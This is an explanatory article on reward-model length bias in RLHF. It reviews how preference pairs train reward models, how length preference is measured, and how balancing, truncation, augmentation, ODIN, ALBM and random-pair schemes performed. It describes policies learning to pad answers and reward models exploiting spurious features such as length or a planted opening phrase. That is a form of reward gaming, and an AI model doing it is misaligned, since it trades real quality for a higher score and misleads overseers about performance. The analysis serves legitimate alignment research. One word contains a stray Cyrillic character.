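# Why reward models still favour longer responses after training on length-balanced preference data

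## How reward models learn from preference pairs, and how a length preference is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers use one to train a language model to give answers people like when they cannot write down a rule for what makes an answer good. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response people prefer, and train the reward model to predict those choices. Its scores then stand in for human judgment while the language model trains. A common fault is that the scores rise with the length of the response, and language models trained on them become wordy.

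If the longer response won most of the comparisons in the training data, a reward model can learn from them to score longer responses higher. Developers have therefore tried length balancing, which means removing pairs until, for each size of length difference, the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter. Knowing which response is longer then doesn't help predict which one was chosen. A reward model trained on such a set can still score longer responses higher. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) balanced three datasets this way in *A Long Way to Go*, and on one of them the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

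To interpret that number, readers need to know how a reward model learns to score responses from preference pairs, and which of several different quantities the researcher is reporting as "length bias".

### From pairs to scores

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label does not record how good either response is or why one was preferred. In the usual design, which *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) follows, developers add one linear layer on top of a language model that already follows instructions. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a number. Nothing in the design refers to length, but the layer can use anything the language model represents about a text, and length is easy to represent.

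The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds that people prefer the first response, which is how Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, interpreted the scores of their own reward model. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

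loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

Suppose the model gives one response a score of 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 0.73. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if they did prefer the first and 1.31 if they preferred the second. The slope of the loss is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a confident wrong prediction changes the model more than a confident correct one.

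The same arithmetic shows why balancing ought to work. Suppose a reward model scores responses by length alone and gives the longer response a lead of 1 in some group of pairs. If the group is balanced, the loss is 0.31 on the half where the longer response is preferred and 1.31 on the other half, for an average of 0.81. A model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on every pair. A pure length rule therefore does worse on balanced data than no rule, and the best weight to put on length is zero. This does not explain how a model that reads the whole text can still end up favouring length.

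The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, which matters for measuring a length preference. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt changes no prediction. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, preference pairs therefore fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A reward model might score every answer about tax law near 5 and every answer about poetry near −2, and no preference pair would have tested whether that gap is justified.

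Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model in training) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-N selection involves no further training. The developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Nakano and colleagues did both, with N set to 4, 16 or 64. People preferred the best-of-64 answers of their largest model to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change which of the N responses is kept or, in theory, which policy is optimal in reinforcement learning.

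### The datasets

Four collections of preference pairs recur in research on this problem, and their labels come from very different places.

Nakano and colleagues collected the WebGPT set by having people compare pairs of answers for accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. Versions of GPT-3 searched the web and wrote the answers with references, mostly to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions on the Stack Exchange sites. The answer with more upvotes counts as chosen, so the preferences come from whichever readers voted.

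In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs without human judges. They had a language model continue the same conversation twice, once with a short instruction to be helpful and once with an instruction to be unhelpful, and automatically labelled the first response as chosen. They argue that this gives cleaner labels than asking a model to judge two similar answers, because the two responses tend to differ more clearly in helpfulness. They also advise wording the two prompts as similarly as possible to minimise other differences, but this doesn't guarantee that the responses will be similar in length. If the "helpful" instruction regularly produces longer text, the chosen response will tend to be the longer one throughout the dataset, and no human annotator will occasionally choose a good short answer instead.

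RM-static is a large subset of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which consists of human-labelled multi-turn dialogues. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on it in *Loose lips sink ships*, and Bu and colleagues used it to test models trained on WebGPT.

For the first three sets, Singhal and colleagues report how often the longer response wins:

| Dataset | Source of the label | Pairs | Mean response length (tokens) | Longer response chosen |
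|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human comparison | 19,600 | 169 | 55.7% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 100,000 | 236 | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Which prompt produced the response | 40,000 | 45 | 63.1% |

The last column gives length-heuristic accuracy, which is the accuracy of always predicting that the longer response is preferred. It depends only on the data, so one can compute it before training a model. A value of 50% means that length alone does not predict the label.

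The percentage of pairs in which the longer response is preferred doesn't show why it is preferred. People may be impressed by length, or the longer answers may be better, and the percentage is the same in both cases. It also doesn't reliably predict how strongly a trained reward model's scores will correlate with length. WebGPT has the weakest preference for longer responses of the three datasets, yet Singhal and colleagues found the strongest correlation between length and score there, 0.72, compared with 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. Their WebGPT reward model agreed with the human label on 61.5% of test pairs, about six percentage points more than a rule that picks the response with more words.

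An overall percentage can also hide a pattern. Longer responses might win when the length difference is small and lose when it is large, yet still win 50% of the time overall. Singhal and colleagues therefore balanced their data separately within each 10-token bin of length difference.

### Correlation across prompts and within them

The simplest way to measure a reward model's length preference is to score many responses to many prompts and correlate score with length. Shen and colleagues plotted 4,000 outputs this way and found that scores clearly tended to rise with length. On the evaluation prompts of the Helpful and Harmless data, their three ordinary reward models had Pearson correlations (which measure how closely the points follow a straight line) of 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18. The Spearman correlations, which use only the rank order, were nearly the same.

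A correlation pooled over prompts in this way reflects both whether longer answers score higher than shorter answers to the same question and whether questions that attract long answers have higher scores overall. The second effect depends partly on the per-prompt constants that training did not determine. An invented example shows how misleading the pooled correlation can be. Prompt A asks for the capital of Peru, prompt B asks how vaccines work, and each has three responses.

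| Prompt | Length (words) | Score | Score with 2 subtracted on prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A | 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A | 60 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 200 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 220 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 240 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

In the first column of scores, the shortest response to each prompt scores highest and the longest scores lowest, so the correlation between length and score within each prompt is −1. Best-of-3 selection with this reward model would therefore return the shortest response every time. Yet the correlation across all six responses is +0.94, and someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the model strongly favours length. Subtracting 2 from every score on prompt B changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor which response wins on each prompt, but it lowers the pooled correlation to −0.18.

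Something similar happens with real models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction by Huang and colleagues that estimates the overall trend of score against length and removes it. The study sampled 64 responses to each of 512 prompts and scored them with five reward models. The correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled responses, but within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. For three of the five models the within-prompt correlation changed sign. In one case it went from +0.088 to −0.228, so a model that had slightly favoured longer candidates now clearly favoured shorter ones. Fein and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their argument for preferring the within-prompt figure does not depend on which method is better, because best-of-N selection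 only compares candidates for the same prompt.

Singhal and colleagues drew eight responses to each prompt, computed the Pearson correlation between length and score among the eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts. They got 0.62 on length-balanced RLCD data this way, so differences between prompts cannot explain the result.

*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training set, reports a pooled correlation between length and score, along with a cruder within-prompt measure. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidates each, the correlation was 0.31, and the longest candidate scored highest on 30.8% of prompts. The paper takes this as a sign that length is not the dominant factor. That seems fair, though 30.8% is well above the 20% expected if length made no difference.

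Even when the correlation between length and score is computed within each prompt, an average near zero can come from a model that ignores length or from one that favours long answers to some prompts and short answers to others. A correlation also doesn't measure how much the score rises per extra word. A tiny gain per word will produce a high correlation if the candidates differ in little besides length, and a large gain may produce a low one if they also differ greatly in quality.

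A reward model's length correlation always depends on the set of responses used to measure it. Lamparth and colleagues define their own measure of how strongly a score depends on a feature relative to a particular distribution of responses, so it changes when the distribution does. Bu and colleagues found that a single ordinary reward model, trained on WebGPT, had a Spearman correlation between score and length of 0.51 on WebGPT, 0.66 on RM-static and 0.36 on Stack.

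### Accuracy when the chosen response is the shorter one

Another approach compares the reward model's error rate on labelled test pairs where the chosen response is longer with its error rate on pairs where the chosen response is shorter. A rule that always picks the longer response would make no errors in the first group and get every pair wrong in the second.

Bu and colleagues split WebGPT pairs by whether the chosen response was longer or shorter, and tested an ordinary reward model on each group. The model erred on 19% of pairs when the chosen response was longer and 64% when it was shorter, which is worse than chance. Its overall agreement with people was 62%, which seems respectable for such noisy data but doesn't reveal this difference.

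Unlike a correlation, the split takes human judgment into account. If a correction lowers the second error rate by raising the first, the table shows both changes. Its weakness is that the two groups may differ in more than length. For example, people may choose the shorter answer in a pair because the longer one, despite having more relevant detail, contains a serious mistake. A reward model that rewards detail and fails to detect the mistake will get this pair wrong even if it gives no weight to length itself. Bu and colleagues call the pairs with a shorter chosen response "length-neutral" and the others "length-sensitive", but those names rest on an assumption about why people chose as they did, which the labels don't record.

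### Changing the length and scoring again

All the measures so far observe responses as they come. The remaining one intervenes: take a response, make it longer or shorter without changing anything else, and see what happens to the score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put this in the language of causal inference. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

effect = average of [s(long version) − s(short version)]

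where the two versions of each response are identical apart from length. The easy substitute is the average score of the responses that happen to be long minus the average score of those that happen to be short. With unlimited data the substitute still gives the wrong answer whenever long responses differ from short ones in some other way that the reward model cares about, such as having fewer typing errors.

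Nobody has pairs of responses that differ only in length, so Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write them. But a language model asked to lengthen a text also tidies it up. One of their examples is an answer from the "Explain Like I'm Five" data about the history of shooting games, typed carelessly and mostly in lower case. The reward model ArmoRM gave the original 0.117 and GPT-4o's longer version 0.155, a gain of 0.038. When GPT-4o shortened its longer version, the score fell only to 0.147. Removing the extra words took away only 0.007 of the gain, so most of it had come from the rewriting.

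To correct for this, they compare the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, instead of with the original. Both texts have then been through GPT-4o, so the effects of its tidying should cancel out on average. They tested the method on a case with a known answer by treating a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length, as a reward model. They selected film reviews so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. Comparing long and short reviews directly showed a false effect of length, which grew as the selection became stronger. The estimate from single rewrites drifted slowly in the opposite direction, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

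For leading reward models of the time, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also compared one reward model with a successor whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. The improvement on length was smaller than it had appeared in the simple comparison.

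This seriously challenges the correlational evidence but does not settle the matter. The cancellation works if GPT-4o makes the same side changes in both directions and the reward model scores those changes separately from length. That is plausible for typing errors but harder to believe for length, since a request for a longer answer invites new material and a request for a shorter one invites cuts. In another example from Reber and colleagues, a list entry noting that solid-state drives come in smaller form factors grew into a full sentence of explanation, and it is unclear whether this added content or only length. They accept that the instruction to the rewriter partly defines what is being measured, and that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective. They add that lengthening short answers and shortening long ones can give substantially different results, so a single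 average may hide an asymmetry.

Tests of length preference differ in how much they hold fixed. Fein and colleagues lengthen correct solutions to maths problems by adding explanation, which keeps the answer correct but changes some of the content. Bu and colleagues also intervene on length, but they measure accuracy instead of score. Their "Length Effect" is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when the chosen response is lengthened and the rejected one shortened, and its accuracy when the reverse is done. Because the метric is an absolute value, it cannot distinguish a model that favours length from one that penalises it.

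### Length correlation and length effect

These measures concern two different quantities. Length correlation is how much scores rise with length across naturally occurring responses, whatever the reason. Length effect is how much the score changes when someone lengthens or shortens a response without changing its content. The pooled and within-prompt figures are length correlations, and the split error rates are also observational. Only rewriting responses measures the length effect, and its accuracy depends on how well the rewrites keep the content fixed.

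A reward model can have a length correlation without a length effect, and vice versa. If a reward model gives credit for each correct and relevant point but none for extra words, and longer answers usually make more such points, its length correlation will be high and its length effect zero. If a reward model instead adds a small bonus for every extra word but subtracts heavily for errors, its length effect is positive, but its length correlation may be zero or negative on responses in which the long ones contain more errors.

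The two measures also lead to different expectations about a policy. Best-of-N selection from ordinary samples follows the within-prompt correlation. If longer candidates tend to score higher, the selected answers will be longer, whether the extra words or the extra content raised their scores. Reinforcement learning can also change the policy so that it produces responses unlike any the original model would have written. The policy can then learn to pad its answers if extra words raise the score by themselves, but if only content raises the score, it has to add content to benefit from writing more.

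Residual length reliance is a preference for longer responses that remains after developers have corrected the training pairs. The term is ambiguous unless one specifies which quantity remains. The 0.62 on balanced RLCD data is a length correlation. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the longer ones still tended to score higher, although the longer response had won only half of the training pairs. This does not show that adding words and nothing else would have raised the same answers' scores.

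## What balancing, truncation and augmentation did to reward models

The figure of 0.62 comes from early experiments, published in 2023, in which Singhal and colleagues changed the training pairs in three ways and kept the usual training method. The reward models trained on the changed pairs all started from Llama-7B, a small model by today's standards. As a check, Singhal and colleagues trained ordinary reward models from the larger Llama-2 13B, and accuracy rose only slightly, but they did not repeat the check with the changed pairs.

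### How each change works

Length balancing groups preference pairs into 10-token bins by the difference in length between the two responses (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then discards pairs within each bin until the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter. Suppose that in one bin the chosen response is about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200. Balancing drops 100 of the 300, leaving 200 of each.

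Balancing has to remove at least 26% of the RLCD pairs, because the longer response wins 63.1% of them. The minimum is 19% for Stack and 11% for WebGPT. Balancing removes more than this if the shorter response wins more often in some bins, because it trims those bins too.

Confidence-based truncation ignores length and removes pairs according to how an earlier reward model ranked them. Singhal and colleagues train that earlier model for E = 5 epochs (passes through the data) and compute for each pair

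confidence = average over epochs 2 to E of [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]

The researchers exclude the first epoch from each pair's value because that epoch's scores are noisy. A large positive value means that the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, a value near zero means that it can hardly separate the two responses, and a large negative value means that it clearly prefers the wrong one. The researchers suspect that a minority of easy pairs teaches the model to rely on length, so they train a new reward model on about half of the pairs, selected using thresholds on this value. They report results from a variant trained on low-confidence pairs. The exact cut is unclear because the printed condition requires values both below the lower threshold and above the upper one, which no pair can satisfy.

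Random-pair augmentation creates new pairs from a response that lost its comparison on one prompt and a response that won on another. It puts both under the first prompt and labels the loser as chosen, since it at least addresses the question. For example, a weak answer about why the sky is blue beats an excellent answer about income tax, a label that makes sense only given the prompt. Singhal and colleagues enlarged each dataset by 25% in this way and saw similar patterns with 50%.

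Augmentation at this scale does not balance a dataset. Even if the shorter response were preferred in every pair added to RLCD, the longer one would still be preferred in just over half of the enlarged set.

### What happened to accuracy and length correlation

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and its within-prompt length correlation.

| Training pairs | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
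|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

Measured by the correlation between reward and length, balancing worked on WebGPT and Stack and failed on RLCD, but the WebGPT model's low accuracy makes its result hard to interpret. After balancing, it ranked 52.6% of roughly 1,600 test pairs correctly, which is barely distinguishable from chance because sampling error alone is about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Always picking the longer response is right on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs. A reward model that has learned almost nothing gives mostly random scores, which don't correlate with length. The WebGPT correlation of −0.13 may therefore show that balancing taught the model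 to disregard length, or only that the model learned very little.

The results on Stack are better evidence that reward models can learn features independent of length, which is how Singhal and colleagues interpret them. The balanced model reached 61.9% accuracy, a little above the 59.6% that length alone would achieve, and the correlation between its rewards and length was close to zero.

On RLCD, the balanced model was right on 73.1% of pairs, ten points more than the length rule, so it had clearly learned a good deal. But it lost seven points of accuracy. Giving up length as a signal can't easily explain the loss, because the model kept nearly all of its length correlation. The smaller training set may explain it. It is also possible that balancing removed the length preference on pairs from the dataset, where accuracy was measured, but not on new responses sampled from a language model,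 where the correlation was measured.

Truncation had little benefit. It barely lowered the correlation on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the correlation fell to 0.31, but accuracy dropped by more than ten points, to the level of the length rule. Training on half as many pairs could account for some of that drop, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random half of the pairs, which would show how much.

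Only augmentation maintained or improved accuracy on all three datasets. It roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and cut it by about a third on the other two. On RLCD, the longer response was still preferred in most pairs after augmentation, yet the correlation fell to 0.43. Balancing removed the imbalance completely but lowered the correlation only to 0.62, so the imbalance in the labels cannot be the main source of the correlation on this dataset.

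Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *ODIN* that the changes tested in these experiments either reduced accuracy or failed to make the correlation small. Balancing on Stack came closest to an exception, but it still reduced accuracy by eight points.

### The policies trained on these reward models

Singhal and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. For each policy, the table shows the average response length in tokens and how often a panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred its answers to those of the policy trained with the unchanged reward model.

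| Reward model | WebGPT length | Preferred | Stack length | Preferred | RLCD length | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 100 | 42% | 203 | 42% | 59 | 37% |
| Unchanged | 230 | 50% | 257 | 50% | 94 | 50% |
| Balanced | not reported | not reported | 148 | 57% | 82 | 44% |
| Truncated | 141 | 44% | 244 | 44% | 97 | 50% |
| Augmented | 139 | 49% | 256 | 58% | 112 | 44% |

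Balancing had opposite effects on the two datasets with results. On Stack, the policy's answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and annotators preferred them to the ordinary policy's long answers. On RLCD, the answers grew from 59 tokens to 82. They grew more with the ordinary reward model, but annotators preferred those longer answers.

The within-prompt correlations do not reliably predict the policies' response lengths. On WebGPT, truncation left a correlation of 0.67 and augmentation one of 0.35, yet the two policies' response lengths ended up within two tokens of each other. On RLCD, the augmented reward model had the lowest correlation, but the policy trained with it produced the longest responses. On Stack, the policy's responses became 27% shorter under a reward model whose correlation was only −0.09. Reinforcement learning can lead a policy to produce responses very different from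 those on which the correlation was measured.

Two features of the set-up also make the results harder to interpret. Training on Stack cut responses off at 256 tokens, so with averages of 257 and 256, both policies were writing up to the limit, and the averages can't show whether augmentation weakened the pressure towards length. The simulated annotators are also a doubtful measure of quality, because win rates based on their judgements can rise a long way even if the reward model reflects nothing about quality except length. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded a policy only for approaching a target length, with no learned reward model, its answers beat those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. With the ordinary reward models, the figures were 58% and 63%.

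### Balancing WebGPT a second time

It is unclear whether the balanced WebGPT model had learned anything. Bu and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same 10-token bins and a different base model, Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2. Their balanced model reached 59.1% accuracy, against 62.2% for an ordinary one, and its correlation between score and length was −0.11. A reward model can therefore learn something useful from balanced WebGPT data and still lose its length correlation there.

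They compared balancing with ODIN, which leaves the data alone and changes the model. Chen and colleagues give the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which response people chose. An extra term in the loss steers them apart:

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

Minimising this term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different parts of the model's internal representation. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality score, hoping that the length head has absorbed whatever part of the labels length can predict.

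Bu and colleagues' method, ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation), builds on ODIN and is described below. The next table gives accuracy and length correlation for all four kinds of reward model. The first three rows cover the same models, trained from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, with different test data. The last two rows cover models built from other base models, apparently trained and tested on WebGPT.

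| Test data and base model | Ordinary | Balanced | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 62.2%, 0.51 | 59.1%, −0.11 | 57.9%, −0.07 | 63.2%, −0.02 |
| RM-static, Vicuna-7B | 63.4%, 0.66 | 63.3%, 0.32 | 63.1%, 0.23 | 65.1%, 0.32 |
| Stack, Vicuna-7B | 60.7%, 0.36 | 54.2%, −0.05 | 54.4%, 0.10 | 59.1%, 0.20 |
| WebGPT, Llama-3-8B | 64.5%, 0.44 | 61.0%, 0.12 | 60.2%, −0.13 | 63.3%, 0.26 |
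| WebGPT, Vicuna-13B | 63.3%, 0.27 | 57.6%, −0.04 | 58.7%, 0.23 | 62.9%, 0.22 |

The balanced model slightly disfavours long responses on WebGPT, but its rewards still have a clearly positive correlation with length on RM-static, the set of multi-turn dialogues. Balancing halved the correlation there without reducing accuracy. On Stack, it removed the correlation but lowered accuracy by 6.5 points.

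These correlations are not directly comparable with those of Singhal and colleagues, because they are Spearman correlations and appear from the description to be pooled over prompts. If so, some of the 0.32 correlation on RM-static could come from differences between prompts.

### Did balancing overcorrect?

Bu and colleagues argue that both balancing and ODIN overcorrect for length, because the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" may well want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a short one. A correction that suppresses length on every question will therefore make the reward model less accurate wherever people had good reason to prefer a longer answer.

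Their evidence comes from splitting the test pairs by length. Balancing raised the error rate from 19% to 44% on the "length-sensitive" pairs, where the chosen response is longer, which they interpret as damage. It lowered the error rate from 64% to 37% on the other pairs.

The problem is that their argument is about questions, but they sort pairs by which response won, so two pairs of answers to the same question can land in different groups. Any reward model that stops favouring the longer response will tend to make more errors on the "length-sensitive" pairs, whether or not length mattered to the people who chose the winners.

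Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, split their test pairs in the same way and gave the groups neutral names. They draw the opposite conclusion from the same pattern, taking lower accuracy on pairs with a longer chosen response as a sign that a model has stopped using length as a shortcut.

Averaging a model's accuracy in the two groups with equal weight helps to separate the two readings. The average shows how the model would do if longer and shorter responses won equally often, in which case favouring either length would not raise its accuracy. The last column below gives this average for the three studies that report both groups.

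| Study and base model | Reward model | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | Ordinary | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
| | Balanced | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| | ODIN | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| | ALBM | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 63.1% |
| | ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 63.9% |
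| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 69.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| | ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |

On this measure the balanced model is slightly better than the ordinary one at telling good answers from bad. Its overall accuracy fell by three points because people chose the longer response more often in the test data, and the model no longer gained from favouring length. Whether this is a real loss depends on why people chose the longer answers, which a split by length cannot show. The balanced model slightly favours short responses, since it errs more often when the chosen one is longer. This fits its correlation of −0.11 and lends some support to the charge of overcorrection, but the ordinary model favours long responses far more than the balanced model favours short ones.

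A reward model can favour longer responses even when its scores have almost no correlation with length. Chen and colleagues' ODIN model, trained on the OpenAssistant conversations, had almost no linear or rank correlation between score and length, and its accuracy was 69.2%, against 70.1% for the ordinary model. But it ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer and only 45% when it was shorter. ODIN's loss computes the correlation over a batch of responses to many prompts, so the model can still prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt when the correlation across the batch is zero. ALBM similarly has a correlation of −0.02 on WebGPT but does much better when the longer response is the correct one.

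ODIN's effect also varied between studies. It produced a model that favoured short responses on WebGPT in Bu and colleagues' study, but only weakened the preference for long ones in the other two.

### A weight on length that depends on the prompt

ALBM keeps the length head instead of discarding it and adds a third head that reads only the prompt. The final score is

score = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

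When the length weight for a prompt is near zero, the reward model compares two responses on quality alone. A larger weight favours the longer response. Bu and colleagues train this weight along with the rest of the model, so the model has to learn from the preference labels which prompts call for longer responses.

On WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, ALBM gave the best accuracy in their comparison, 63.2%, and the best average over the two groups. They also tested whether the weight follows what people want. In four categories of Reddit posts (academia, cooking, baking and legal advice), they measured how much the model's accuracy depended on which response was longer, and compared this with how strongly human ratings rose with length. ALBM followed the human pattern more closely than an ordinary model or ODIN did, but four categories is a small sample. ALBM also did not outperform the ordinary model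 in every setting. On Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model and kept a correlation above 0.2, though it still improved on balancing and ODIN.

Bu and colleagues also trained policies with the Vicuna-7B reward models. Before reinforcement learning, the average answer had 198 tokens. The ordinary reward model raised this to 261, ALBM to 228 and ODIN to 206, while the balanced reward model cut it to 125. GPT-4o compared each of the other three policies with the ordinary reward model's policy. The balanced model's policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and ALBM's won 37% and lost 28%.

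The balanced policy's loss agrees with what Singhal and colleagues found on RLCD and contradicts what they found on Stack. Shortening responses from 261 tokens to 125 may well have removed useful content. Language models used as judges also tend to favour longer answers, which would count against the shortest policy in the comparison. Bu and colleagues do not correct for this bias. They also don't say how many prompts they used, so a gap as small as ODIN's could be chance.

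Some later work uses a weaker form of balancing and adds other corrections. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reward models to decide which preference pairs to keep for training a policy. They sort pairs only by whether the chosen response is longer, without bins, and use a "temperature" to make the proportions sampled from the two groups more equal. At a temperature of 1, a 60–40 split would become 55–45. They also add an explicit length penalty to the loss.

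### Random pairs on a larger scale

In *RRM*, a study mostly from Google DeepMind, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) turned random pairing into a full training scheme. The scheme targets any feature that can make a response preferred regardless of the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. They point out that ordinary preference pairs may not expose such a feature, because both responses always address the prompt. If the longer answers in a dataset are also the better ones, a model that scores length can fit the labels as well as one that scores quality.

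The augmentation combines each prompt's two responses with the four responses to two other prompts drawn at random. These six responses form 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label. In eight pairs, only one response was written for the prompt, and it is labelled the winner. In the other six, neither response was written for the prompt, and the pair is labelled a tie. Singhal and colleagues had used only one of these combinations, pairing a losing response to the prompt with a winning response to another.

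The scheme yields 14 new pairs for each original one, and most are too easy to improve the model much. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. Their training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Unlike the reward models discussed so far, which score each response separately, theirs reads both responses together and gives the probability that one is better.

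In the original data, the chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs. In the enlarged set, the lengths are much more even, and the chosen responses are slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. The lengths are more even because, before filtering, every response is chosen as often as it is rejected in the new pairs, so neither side can be longer on average. The filter probably makes the chosen responses slightly shorter, because it keeps the pairs the reward model gets wrong, and a model that favours length makes its mistakes where the response that fits the prompt is the shorter one.

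This evenness holds only for the enlarged set as a whole. Among the 700,000 original pairs it still contains, the longer response wins about 60% of the time. A model could match nearly all the labels by checking whether each response fits the prompt and leaning towards the longer one when both do. A policy's answers usually do fit the prompt, so such a model would usually lean towards the longer one when ranking them.

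In practice the trained model performed much better than this worst case. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled response pairs, its average accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 80.6% for the same model trained on the original pairs. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Liu and colleagues don't report how reward correlates with length for either model, so the evidence on length comes from the answers each model selected. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The selected answers averaged 2,992 characters with the ordinary model and 1,770 with the augmented one. The augmented model's selections also won more comparisons against GPT-4's answers on the AlpacaEval-2 benchmark, 63.0% compared with 57.6%. Adjusting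 for the judge's bias toward longer answers widened the gap to 62.8% compared with 40.5%. With a smaller reward model, Gemma-2-2b-it, augmentation reduced the average length from 2,316 characters to 1,870.

They also trained policies with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. The reward model supplied the pairs by picking the best and worst of five sampled answers. Answers averaged 2,416 characters with the ordinary reward model, 1,723 with the augmented one and 1,559 with ODIN. ODIN's shorter answers won fewer comparisons than the augmented model's, whether or not the comparisons were adjusted for length. Leaving out the tied pairs made almost no difference, so the effect of augmentation seems to come from the pairs that set a fitting response against an unfitting one.

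These results show a large reduction in the preference for long answers, but some of it may remain. Liu and colleagues do not give the average length of Gemma's unselected answers, so we can't tell whether 1,770 characters is longer or shorter than a random pick. The policies may also have learned to exploit some other feature, even though their answers were shorter and won more often. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule this out.

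A separate experiment supports the claim that training on random pairs makes reward models rely less on features unrelated to the prompt. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and trained an ordinary and an augmented reward model. To test the models, they added the phrase to sampled answers at random and had each model choose among them. The augmented model picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one. In this experiment the phrase was independent of the answers' content, unlike length in any of the experiments above.

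The labels on the new pairs can also be wrong. Augmentation labels an unsafe response to the prompt as better than a harmless response to a different one, and labels a safe and an unsafe response as tied if both came from other prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filtering the new pairs for safety.

### What varies between the results

The effect of balancing depends heavily on the dataset. With the same base model and procedure, balancing removed the within-prompt correlation on Stack but barely changed it on RLCD. Even before any correction, the correlation depends on what the labels judge. When Singhal and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on harmlessness labels, its within-prompt correlation was about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are both short and harmless.

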